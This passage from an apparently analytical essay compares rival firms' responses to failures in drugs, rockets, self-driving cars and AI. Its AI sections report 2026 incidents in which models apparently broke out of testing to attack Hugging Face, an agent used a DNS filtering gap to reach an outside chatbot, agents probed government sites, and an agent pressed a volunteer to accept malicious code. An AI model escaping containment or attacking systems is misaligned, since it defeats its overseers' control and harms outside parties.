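The odds of using a remaining diet drug were 33 percent lower one year after the fen-phen withdrawal than in the year before it, and 56 percent lower after three years. Of the 19 people in the survey who took Pondimin or Redux in 1997, 18 gave up diet drugs altogether instead of switching.

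These figures fit the worked example. Pondimin and Redux had 46.9 percent of the market, so their rivals could have gained many customers. But if only one user in 19 switches, s is about 0.05, and the rivals lose more users than they gain once about 5 percent of their own users leave. This estimate is rough because it comes from 19 people. Fear may not explain the whole decline. Phentermine competed with the withdrawn drugs but was also the other half of the fen-phen combination, so some patients had less reason to take it after the withdrawal.

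The results for all six classes varied widely:

| Withdrawn drug | Condition | Withdrawn drug's share of its market | Change in odds of using a remaining drug, one year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pondimin and Redux | Obesity | 46.9% | 33% lower |
| Duract | Pain | 1.2% | 11% lower |
| Posicor | High blood pressure | 0.3% | No clear change |
| Propulsid | Heartburn | 57.7% | 54% higher |
| Lotronex | Irritable bowel syndrome | 8.1% | 32% lower |
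| Baycol | High cholesterol | 4.7% | 52% higher |

Market share alone does not predict whether rivals gain or lose. Propulsid and the two diet drugs each had around half of their markets, yet the remaining heartburn drugs gained users and the remaining diet drugs lost them. Willingness to switch may have mattered more. About half of the 37 Baycol users in the survey switched to another cholesterol drug, a far higher proportion than among the diet drug users. Cawley and Rizzo suggest that patients are more likely to stay with a class of drugs when the others in it seem free of the fault, when those drugs work especially well, and when there are few alternatives outside the class. They had no measurements to test this.

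Use of heartburn and cholesterol drugs was already rising before the withdrawals, so Cawley and Rizzo caution against attributing the later increases to the withdrawals alone.

Some of the apparent spillover may also have another explanation. The painkiller Duract had barely 1 percent of its market, but three years after its withdrawal in 1998, the odds of using one of the remaining painkillers had fallen by 32 percent. Celebrex and Vioxx both came on the market in 1999, and Cawley and Rizzo don't list either among the remaining drugs. Many patients may have switched to these popular new products, whatever they thought about Duract.

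Cawley and Rizzo's own summaries also differ. They conclude in the abstract of their 2005 working paper that the remaining drugs gained overall, but the results in its revised text mostly point to spillover. The published version, *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (2008), reports stronger evidence of spillover than of competitive gain.

Zhang's findings were more favourable for rivals. Sales of competing brands rose after the withdrawals of Baycol and the diabetes drug Rezulin, and the results were broadly similar for a group of other withdrawals that included Duract and Posicor. However, rivals' marketing became less effective.

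Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Zhang analysed sales of particular brands, whereas Cawley and Rizzo asked whether people used any remaining drug in the class. They also defined the market differently. Cawley and Rizzo left Rezulin out because they considered it the only drug in its class, while Zhang counted two other diabetes drugs, Actos and Avandia, as its competitors. Such a choice can reverse the result. In the Vioxx figures, a researcher who looked only at Bextra would find severe spillover, while one who looked only at older painkillers would find competitive gain.

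### What shareholders expected

Share prices are another kind of evidence. They respond within days and reflect the sales, new laws and lawsuits that investors expect for years ahead. A company can therefore gain customers from a rival's failure and still lose market value.

*Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda, 2002) covered withdrawals between 1966 and 1998. It found that shareholders of the failing company lost money when reports of harmful reactions appeared and again when the company withdrew the drug. They lost less if many companies had withdrawn the same type of drug, perhaps because investors blame a company less for a fault it shares with others. According to Cawley and Rizzo, the study also found that competitors' shares had risen significantly five days after the announcements.

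Cawley and Rizzo cite a 1985 study of withdrawals between 1974 and 1982 in which Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found the opposite. Rival drug companies' shares fell by an average of 1 percent over the two weeks around the bad news. The two studies covered different years, measured share prices over different lengths of time, and may have counted different companies as rivals. A company that makes unrelated medicines may face stricter rules after a withdrawal but, unlike a direct competitor, cannot win the failed drug's customers.

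In 1994, David Dranove and Chris Olsen examined 18 pieces of bad news about prescription drugs. According to Collins and colleagues, the study found that competitors' share prices fell although their sales did not change significantly, and Dranove and Olsen suspected that investors expected tighter regulation. Cawley and Rizzo describe the same study as finding no net effect on rivals' shares, so it is weak support for this explanation. Still, investors who feared new rules after Vioxx would have been right, because Congress tightened drug safety law in 2007.

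Studies of other industries roughly fit the idea that a failure hurts rivals when they share the fault. Shares in nuclear energy companies fell after the Three Mile Island accident, and airline shares have fallen after a competitor's crash. By contrast, Bridgestone's tyre recall helped other tyre makers, and research on car recalls suggests they had no effect on competitors. An accident at one nuclear plant raises questions about the technology that all plants use, while a faulty tyre is easy to blame on one manufacturer.

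### OpenAI's customers after the break-in

The July 2026 break-in could have helped OpenAI's rivals, as the Vioxx withdrawal briefly helped Celebrex. OpenAI had many customers, and they could switch to another chatbot in minutes.

An episode earlier that year shows how fast they can move. At the end of February, OpenAI confirmed an agreement with the US Department of Defense. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) cites figures from the market research company Sensor Tower showing that the number of people in the United States removing the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on 28 February from the day before. The typical daily change over the previous month had been 9 percent. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* adds that US downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, passed ChatGPT's for the first time that day. Over the week, Claude's downloads were roughly 20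 times their January level.

These figures do not measure how many customers OpenAI lost. A 295 percent jump means that nearly four times as many people removed the app as on the previous day, but they could still be a small share of ChatGPT's users. Similarweb, which produced the weekly comparison, also cautioned that factors besides the defence agreement may have contributed. The direction is still clear. People objected to a decision made by OpenAI, and that gave Claude's users no reason to leave, so q was probably close to zero.

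The break-in gave ordinary customers little reason to think that the product they used had failed them, because it happened in an internal test and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Customers who did want a safer company soon had less reason to choose Anthropic, because it disclosed break-ins by its own models. For both reasons, fewer customers were likely to switch than in February. The result would also depend on how readily people judge every AI system by the failure of one, which researchers can test in experiments.

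User numbers for July would be hard to interpret in any case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reported the news on 21 July, so any before-and-after comparison should use that date. But GPT-5.6 Sol also came out that month, and a new model can attract users while a scandal drives others away. After 30 July, the figures would also include any reaction to Anthropic's disclosure. Customers therefore knew about OpenAI's failure but not Anthropic's for only nine days, which is too short to reveal much about businesses that buy AI on long contracts.

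By 24 July, executives at other AI companies were calling on OpenAI to release more details, as Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). For safety, they needed to know the cause so they could check whether their own tests had the same weakness. They may also have had a commercial motive, since their customers would have less reason to worry if the details showed that the fault lay in how OpenAI had set up its test.

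### Investors and the calls for a slowdown

OpenAI was not publicly traded in July 2026, so nobody could run an event study on it like Rotthoff's study of Merck. The nearest substitute is the stock of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owns about 13 percent of OpenAI.

SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13 percent on 14 September 2026. Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) connected the fall with growing demands to slow the industry down. Shares in South Korea's SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, fell 5.3 percent the same day, and Samsung Electronics fell 2.8 percent, according to the Associated Press report *Asian are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (2026) in the New Indian Express.

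The fall in chipmakers' share prices looks like spillover. A customer who leaves OpenAI for a competitor still uses a product that needs memory chips, so the switch should do chipmakers little harm, whereas an industry-wide slowdown would hurt them. But the fall came nearly eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and investors were reacting to the calls for a slowdown. The break-in may have made those calls more persuasive, but the fall in share prices doesn't show how much of the pressure for a slowdown came from it.

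Lenders were less worried. SoftBank sought to borrow $10 billion for OpenAI and obtained $11.87 billion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*. Lenders and shareholders could reasonably react differently to the same news, because lenders mainly need SoftBank to repay the loan, while shareholders' returns depend on how fast AI companies grow.

SoftBank's shares also move sharply for other reasons. On 20 November they fell by as much as 16.58 percent, more than in September, while technology shares were falling across Asia after losses on Wall Street, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). The larger fall doesn't by itself show that November brought worse news about OpenAI. An event study would first subtract the movement of the wider market, which would probably make the September fall look smaller too, since other AI-related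 shares fell at the same time.

### Companies that expected new restrictions

The dispute over open-weight models is earlier evidence of spillover and is more closely linked to the break-in. The letter against a ban appeared on Friday 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, and its signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia's group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, followed on Monday 27 July. The companies were acting to protect open models, even though OpenAI's closed models had carried out the attack.

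Perrigo explains why they might have felt exposed. Many people in the field believe that open-weight models are only three to six months behind the best closed models, so they could soon be capable of similar attacks. Users can sometimes strip out their safeguards, and once people have downloaded a model, nobody can reliably find and delete every copy. A government that wanted to prevent another break-in could therefore restrict open-weight models, even though they had played no part in this one.

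Dranove and Olsen suspected that drug investors also expected a failure at one company to lead to rules for all of them. The letter is more direct evidence than a share price, because the signatories named the restriction they wanted to prevent. But it is less precise, because a company gives up almost nothing by signing a letter, so the letter does not show how likely the signatories thought a ban was.

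The companies had another reason to worry besides the break-in. On 20 July, a day before OpenAI's disclosure, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese AI models, many of which are open-weight. The companies might have written a letter even without the break-in. But Nvidia explicitly tied its alliance to it, arguing that the attack on Hugging Face showed why defenders need advanced AI that they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers.

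Nvidia was also promoting its own products with that argument, because it sells the chips on which organisations run such models. Hugging Face had just needed one of these models, so the break-in could bring new customers to the makers of open-weight models, but it also increased the risk of a ban.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter after it first appeared, but Anthropic, which makes closed models, did not. The government testing that Amodei proposed would cover closed models too, so it would also burden Anthropic. It could still give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors if Anthropic found the tests easier to pass, much as Celebrex benefited for a few months while doctors believed it was safer than Vioxx.

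## Pauses after a failure: who stops and for how long

A company that stops work after a failure gives its rivals time to catch up or get further ahead. How much time depends partly on who decides when work can restart. A regulator decides in an ordered grounding, while the company decides in a voluntary pause, which is a temporary halt without a legal order. Rivals that have had no failure sometimes pause too, but much less often.

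### Rockets

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. No shuttle flew again until 29 September 1988, 32 months later.

NASA both ran the shuttle and decided when it was safe to fly, so legally this was closer to a voluntary pause than an ordered grounding. But President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission, which told NASA to redesign the joint and let independent experts oversee the work. By late 1987 NASA was aiming to fly again on 2 June 1988. That December, part of the redesigned booster's nozzle failed in a ground test, and the launch slipped by months.

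Three other rockets stopped flying that spring, each because of its own failure rather than Challenger's. On 18 April 1986 a Titan 34D exploded seconds after lift-off with a spy satellite aboard. On 3 May a Delta rocket lost engine power, and controllers had to destroy it along with its weather satellite. The United States now had no working rocket for its heaviest satellites. Europe's Ariane, the shuttle's main competitor for commercial customers, failed on 31 May and did not fly again for more than 15 months.

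On 15 August 1986 Reagan announced that the shuttle would no longer launch commercial satellites. The government later allowed only narrow exceptions, so for most of these satellites the pause in shuttle launches was permanent. Before the accident, NASA had sold shuttle launches at subsidised prices that private companies could not match. The makers of Delta, Atlas and Titan could now compete for those customers, and Ariane won many of them once it was flying again. The shuttle's rivals gained this market because government policy changed, regardless of what satellite owners thought of the shuttle's safety.

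NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the hole as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The next shuttle flew on 26 July 2005, nearly 30 months later. The accident investigators had listed 15 steps for NASA to take before that flight, and NASA launched even though an outside task group judged that it had fully completed only 12. Foam came off the tank again during the launch, and NASA stopped flights for almost another year.

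The Falcon 9 grounding of July 2024 was far shorter. On 11 July the upper stage of a Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, leaked liquid oxygen and left 20 of the company's own Starlink internet satellites in an orbit too low to survive. The FAA grounded the rocket, which had flown more than 300 successful missions in a row. SpaceX traced the leak to a cracked line leading to a pressure sensor. The rocket could fly without the sensor, so SpaceX removed both. On 25 July the FAA decided that the problem did not endanger the public and let Falcon 9 fly while the investigation continued. Flights resumed on 27 July.

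| Rocket | Failure | Next flight | Time on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle (Challenger) | 28 January 1986 | 29 September 1988 | 32 months |
| Titan 34D | 18 April 1986 | 26 October 1987 | 18 months |
| Delta | 3 May 1986 | 5 September 1986 | 4 months |
| Ariane | 31 May 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 15 months |
| Space shuttle (Columbia) | 1 February 2003 | 26 July 2005 | 30 months |
| Falcon 9 | 28 June 2015 | 21 December 2015 | 6 months |
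| Falcon 9 | 1 September 2016 | 14 January 2017 | 4 months |
| Falcon 9 | 11 July 2024 | 27 July 2024 | 2 weeks |

The pauses differed in length largely because some repairs were harder than others. NASA had to redesign the shuttle's boosters and test-fire them at full scale on the ground before it could trust them. Engineers could fix Delta's electrical fault in a few months, and in 2024 SpaceX only had to remove a part.

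The shuttle also carried people, so NASA had to be satisfied that the next crew would probably return safely. The FAA only had to be satisfied that Falcon 9 would not hurt anyone on the ground, and a rocket can meet that test and still be quite likely to lose its cargo.

None of the three Falcon 9 failures involved a crew, yet the grounding in 2015 lasted about twelve times as long as the one in 2024, so the absence of a crew can't be the whole explanation. The explosions in 2015 and 2016 destroyed the rockets, and investigators had to work out the causes from debris and the last fractions of a second of data. In 2024 the damaged stage stayed in one piece long enough to release its satellites. SpaceX was also launching every few days by then, and it used the first flight back to carry more of its own satellites, so no customer had to take the risk.

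Urgency seems to have shortened pauses less than one might expect. In 1986 the United States had no way to launch its heaviest satellites except the shuttle, yet it waited 32 months to fly it again.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. The software did not account for people crossing outside marked crossings. The employee behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone.

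Uber immediately stopped its tests on public roads in Arizona, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. Eight days later, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state, which made the voluntary pause there mandatory. Uber closed its Arizona test programme in May. It returned to public roads in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, nine months after the death, with Pennsylvania's approval. The cars kept to 25 miles an hour and each carried two employees, as they had until Uber cut the number to one a few months before the accident.

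Some rivals stopped as well. Toyota said that the death might affect its test drivers emotionally. NuTonomy, a start-up testing in Boston, stopped because the city asked it to. Nvidia, which had supplied computing hardware for Uber's cars, wanted to learn from the accident before continuing its own road tests. All three said their halts were temporary.

The leading companies, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, kept testing their cars. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said its cars would have coped with the situation in Tempe. On 27 March, the day Nvidia's halt became public, Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars. In early December it launched a paid ride service in the Phoenix suburbs, which include Tempe, about two weeks before Uber's cars returned to public roads.

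Waymo had more to lose from a pause than Toyota, which was years away from selling rides. It could also argue that the fault was Uber's alone. Arizona's governor evidently accepted a similar argument, because his order applied only to Uber.

### Withdrawn AI products

Companies have withdrawn AI products much faster than NASA or Uber stopped their tests, and usually for less serious failures. Meta released a demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, on 15 November 2022. Users soon showed that it wrote confident nonsense and invented references. Meta took the demonstration down after three days and never put it back, although researchers could still download the model. The withdrawal did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT, which also invented references, on 30 November.

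In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people. Google had tuned it to show people of varied ethnic backgrounds, and it did so even when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said a few days later that the feature should be back within a couple of weeks. It returned after six months, first for paying subscribers. The rest of Gemini stayed available throughout, as did rival image generators.

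OpenAI made an even shorter withdrawal in April 2025, after an update led ChatGPT to flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. It began removing the update within four days and barely interrupted the service, because it went back to the previous version.

These withdrawals did the companies little harm. Galactica earned no money, Google removed only one feature from Gemini, and OpenAI could return ChatGPT to an older version. None of the three companies had to stop developing its next model, the kind of pause that would give rivals the most time.

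### Why a rival keeps going

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause development or continue. The table below illustrates their incentives with invented numbers. In each cell, the first number is A's total gain or loss and the second is B's. These totals could include money, market position and safety.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | −1, −1 | −4, +2 |
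| **A continues** | +2, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B pauses, A can pause and lose 1 or continue and gain 2. If B continues, A can pause and lose 4 or continue and lose 3. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither pauses and each loses 3, although each would lose only 1 if both paused.

Suppose that A has a visible failure, and the prospect of lawsuits, angry customers or a worse accident lowers A's payoff from continuing by 4. If B pauses, A gets 2 − 4 = −2 by continuing and −1 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −3 − 4 = −7 by continuing and −4 by pausing. So A pauses whatever B does. B's payoffs haven't changed, but it now knows A will pause, so it continues and gets 2 instead of the −3 it would have got without A's failure.

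A smaller cost would also have stopped A. Since B will continue either way, A compares −4 with −3 − c, where c is the added cost, and pauses if c is greater than 1. With A paused, B compares −1 with 2 − c, so it pauses only if c is greater than 3. The threshold for the cost of spillover from A's failure to B is therefore three times the threshold for stopping A, because continuing is more profitable for B when its rival is absent.

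If both companies bore the cost of 4, both would pause and each would lose only 1. Leaving aside the harm to the victims, both would be better off than if neither had failed. A government could get the same result without a failure by charging both companies more than 3 for continuing, or by ordering both to stop. Most groundings don't do this, because they apply to one type of rocket and its competitors can keep flying.

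### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI responded to the July 2026 break-in with several overlapping halts. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running on its research computers in any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon allowed some code to run again under tighter limits, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and OpenAI used it to strengthen its research systems against attack and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no restart date, while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Many jobs involving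 Astra, a forthcoming model, also remained on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI attributed the pause to both the break-in and Astra's results in early tests on 7 August. Astra had played no part in the break-in, but it did so well in the tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model at that level could find and exploit serious weaknesses in well-defended systems by itself. It is therefore hard to say how much of the pause the break-in caused. OpenAI might have slowed down over Astra alone, though probably less urgently if its models had not just attacked another company.

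Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, he put safety ahead of "any company's momentum" but still expected to release new models soon, because the pause would delay only later ones. Like Google with Gemini, OpenAI paused part of its work while continuing to sell its products.

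The next pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be searching for information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The agent used the gap to reach a public chatbot outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI reported that its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. The company considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it still stopped training its latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to software developers carried on as usual.

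OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need more pauses. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. Training restarted under stricter containment rules, but OpenAI did not restart the run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new one with more training against such behaviour.

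A less serious incident thus led to a wider halt. A likely explanation is that another attack on an outside company would have looked much worse after the July break-in. Public outcry over the September incident can't have caused the pause, because the public did not yet know about the incident when the pause began.

### Whether any rival stopped

At first, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, behaved like company B. In mid-August it said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies seemed to have swapped roles, because Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public.

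Two weeks later, on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused some work. It had stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on its unreleased models for several weeks. It had also stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on those models and had briefly stopped its own. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for human review or better monitoring software.

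The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic had halted only part of its training. But if the halt began "several weeks" before 31 August, it was probably under way by about the time Anthropic was arguing that it did not need one. A pause inside an AI company can evidently go unnoticed for weeks, even by reporters looking for one.

Anthropic was pausing partly because of its own failures: the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July and the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which the agent that pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code was running on an Anthropic model. This corresponds to the case in the example where the cost of 4 falls on both companies. OpenAI also influenced Anthropic indirectly, because Anthropic began reviewing its past tests in July after reading OpenAI's disclosure. A failure at one company can therefore lead a rival to look for its own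 failures and then pause.

On 2 September, when *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared the two halts, Anthropic was only the second leading AI company to reveal one. Google and Meta had not announced any by then. They may have paused without telling anyone, as Anthropic had for a time, but the public record up to that date does not show any major AI company stopping its training solely because of the July 2026 break-in.

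The example treats a pause as all or nothing, but in 2026 both companies stopped only the work that seemed most dangerous, and so lost much less than they would have in a complete halt. Nolan describes them as competing to appear more serious about safety while trying not to lose customers to a more capable model. A good reputation would reduce the loss of 4 that the example assigns to a company that pauses alone. If the reputation were worth 2, that company would lose only 2, and it would do better to pause even if its rival was certain to continue.

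### Calls for everyone to slow down

In the weeks after the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a system that could slow the development of frontier AI if necessary. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and their companies endorsed it within hours. The two companies then announced pauses. Some people in the industry credited the letter, but the incidents that prompted it are at least as good an explanation.

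In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Altman publicly supported the call.

Neither man proposed that his company should stop for good while others carried on. This matches the example, where a company that understood its position would refuse to pause alone but welcome a rule that made both companies pause. A cynic could add that a company loses nothing by calling for a rule it doesn't expect to get. The pauses are better evidence of sincerity, because they delayed valuable work.

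Amodei announced a further delay on 30 November. Anthropic had put off pretraining (the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but the passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) refers to pretraining. Anthropic had separately held back some finished models until it had better software for blocking misuse.

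Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. If so, the delay is the clearest exception to the example, in which a company without a failure never pauses. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CyberScoop interpreted the delay as partly an attempt to get competitors to call for a larger halt. Amodei also proposed a federal law that could require pauses in training, but he did not think stopping AI development altogether was feasible or desirable.

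Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that a company should pause until it reaches a set standard of safety, rather than for a fixed period. NASA did roughly this with the shuttle after Challenger. Under a fixed deadline, it might have flown in June 1988 despite the failed nozzle test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that pauses should be predictable and that outsiders should be able to verify them.

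A pause is much harder to verify in AI than in rocketry, where anyone can watch the launches. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now move on to the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the promise was so public that an employee would probably speak up if it were false.

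## What an industry learns from a failure

A pause gives a company time to find out what went wrong. Whether the industry becomes safer depends on how the company uses that time and on whether its rivals study the failure too. Rocket launches provide some of the best data on this, because failed launches are expensive, hard to hide and easy to tell from successes.

### Evidence from 4,663 launches

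In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined 4,663 attempts to reach orbit, made by 36 organisations in nine countries from Sputnik 1 in October 1957 to March 2004. A little over 9 percent of the launches failed, though accounts of the paper differ on the exact number. Strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* gives 426, while Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, gives 443.

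Madsen and Desai wanted to know whether an organisation's past successes and failures predicted the result of its next launch. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bS + cF + other factors

Madsen and Desai found that the more failed rocket launches an organisation had behind it, the less likely its next launch was to fail. The effect of past successes was indistinguishable from zero.

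The analysis also gave old experience less weight than recent experience. After a year, organisations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures and only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, 56 percent of the lesson from a failure would remain after five years, and less than 1 percent of the lesson from a success. The figure for successes means little, though, because successes had no measurable effect in the first place.

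Organisations also improved after others' failures, but not measurably after others' successes. If this is right, a rocket company can learn from a rival's accident without having one itself.

Madsen and Desai compared each organisation with its own earlier record, so their findings don't make a company that has just failed the safest choice for the next satellite. A company whose failure rate drops from 20 to 15 percent has improved more than one that stays at 5 percent, but it is still three times as likely to fail.

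Large failures taught organisations more than small ones. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) illustrates this with two space shuttle flights. In 2002, insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. The mission went ahead, NASA counted it as a success, and hardly anyone investigated. Months later, foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged Columbia. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

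The foam loss on Atlantis had already revealed much of the danger. The disaster mainly gave NASA a reason to look for the cause and the authority to act on it. Desai advised studying near misses and small failures closely instead of waiting for a large one.

### A possible statistical illusion

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, argued that studies of this type can find learning where there is none. In their example, they simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a constant 1 percent chance of failure, and analysed them with the usual method. Each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points.

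The illusion comes from how the counts build up. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes climbs. Each stretch ends in a failure, so failures tend to occur when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch, which makes success look dangerous. The model can then fit the true failure rate, which is constant, only by making past failures look protective. A second problem made chance results look significant nearly half the time in the simulated data, instead of the expected 5 percent.

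Bennett and Snyder listed Madsen and Desai's study among those that used this method, but they did not reanalyse the launch data. They acknowledged that extra variables or different ways of counting could reduce the problem, and Madsen and Desai's fading counts may have done so. The illusion should also make past successes look harmful, which doesn't fully match Madsen and Desai's results.

Bennett and Snyder applied a safer method to liver transplants, looking only at how one operation's result affected the next few, and found little evidence of learning. In some versions of the analysis, a failure made another failure more likely. This doesn't settle the question for rockets, because a lost rocket usually leads to a long investigation and a failed operation may not.

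Even a perfect statistical model could not show what an organisation had learned. The organisation's next launch after a failure might succeed because engineers understood the fault, because managers were more careful for a while, or because the mission was easier. Learning from other organisations' failures is even harder to isolate, because materials and computers improved over the same decades as the worldwide total of failed launches grew.

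The launch record is simpler evidence that the industry improved. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Past Half Century of Engineering* (2015) reports a talk by Wanda Austin, then head of the Aerospace Corporation, which provides technical advice to the US Air Force. Austin said the industry had six launch failures in the 1990s and then 96 successes in a row from 1999, and she credited the lessons of the failures. If each launch had still had a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of 96 straight successes would have been less than 1 percent. Austin's organisation had an interest in her explanation, but luck alone does not convincingly explain the run.

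### The same wire, twelve years later

An industry can also forget the lessons of a failure. The main engine of the Delta rocket that failed on 3 May 1986 shut down 71 seconds after lift-off because a wire had rubbed against part of the rocket's structure. The damaged wire caused brief short circuits, which cut power to the box of switches controlling the engine.

The Space Review's *All things old are new again* recounts that, after the failure, special teams inspected the wiring of other rockets and generally found much to criticise. Engineers tested how insulation wears and introduced new procedures and tools to protect wires during launch preparations.

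On 12 August 1998, a Titan 4A took off from Cape Canaveral with a secret payload. A chafed wire briefly cut power to its guidance system, which reset its clock to the moment of launch. As a result, 40 seconds into the flight, the system began the turn that a rocket makes just after lift-off, and the strain broke the rocket apart.

The two rockets came from different manufacturers, and NASA launched one and the Air Force the other. At Madsen and Desai's average rate of forgetting, by 1998 people would have retained about a quarter of what they learned in 1986. But one repeated failure can't show that the inspections were useless, because nobody knows how many other failures they prevented.

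The Space Review blames repeated rocket failures on engineers seldom writing down what they had learned. They relied on older colleagues to speak up when a new design repeated an old mistake, but staff cuts and company mergers in the 1990s removed many of those people. SpaceX, a new company with little of this experience, lost its second Falcon 1 rocket when fuel sloshed in the tanks, almost 51 years after the same problem had destroyed a Jupiter missile.

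Organisations can also forget lessons while the people who remember them still work there. After Challenger, NASA expanded its safety staff and raised their status. According to UT Austin's *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016), the lessons faded as managers put more weight on meeting deadlines.

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) describes a similar cycle among drug companies. After a serious error, a company focuses more on safety. As time passes, it shifts its attention back to developing new products and becomes more vulnerable to another error. If AI companies follow the same cycle, they will look more careful in the months after a visible failure than they will be a few years later.

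An organisation's standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from the organisation's standards as normal because earlier departures did not end in disaster. Before Challenger was lost, engineers had found damage to the booster seals after several flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. In *System Effects* (2005), Vaughan stresses that each decision to keep launching made sense to the people who made it.

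Before the Columbia accident, NASA had come to treat foam loss as normal in the same way. The investigators criticised NASA's "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices", as quoted in Sigma Pi Sigma's *Space is Hard*. They also found that barriers inside NASA had kept important safety information from the people who needed it.

OpenAI carried on after several warnings before the July 2026 break-in, but poor communication fits the known facts better than normalisation of deviance. Lemieux and Abouzeid call normalisation of deviance an untested hypothesis in this case, since a single episode can't show that an organisation repeatedly accepted the same deviation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call in June knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not.

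### Similar incidents at other organisations

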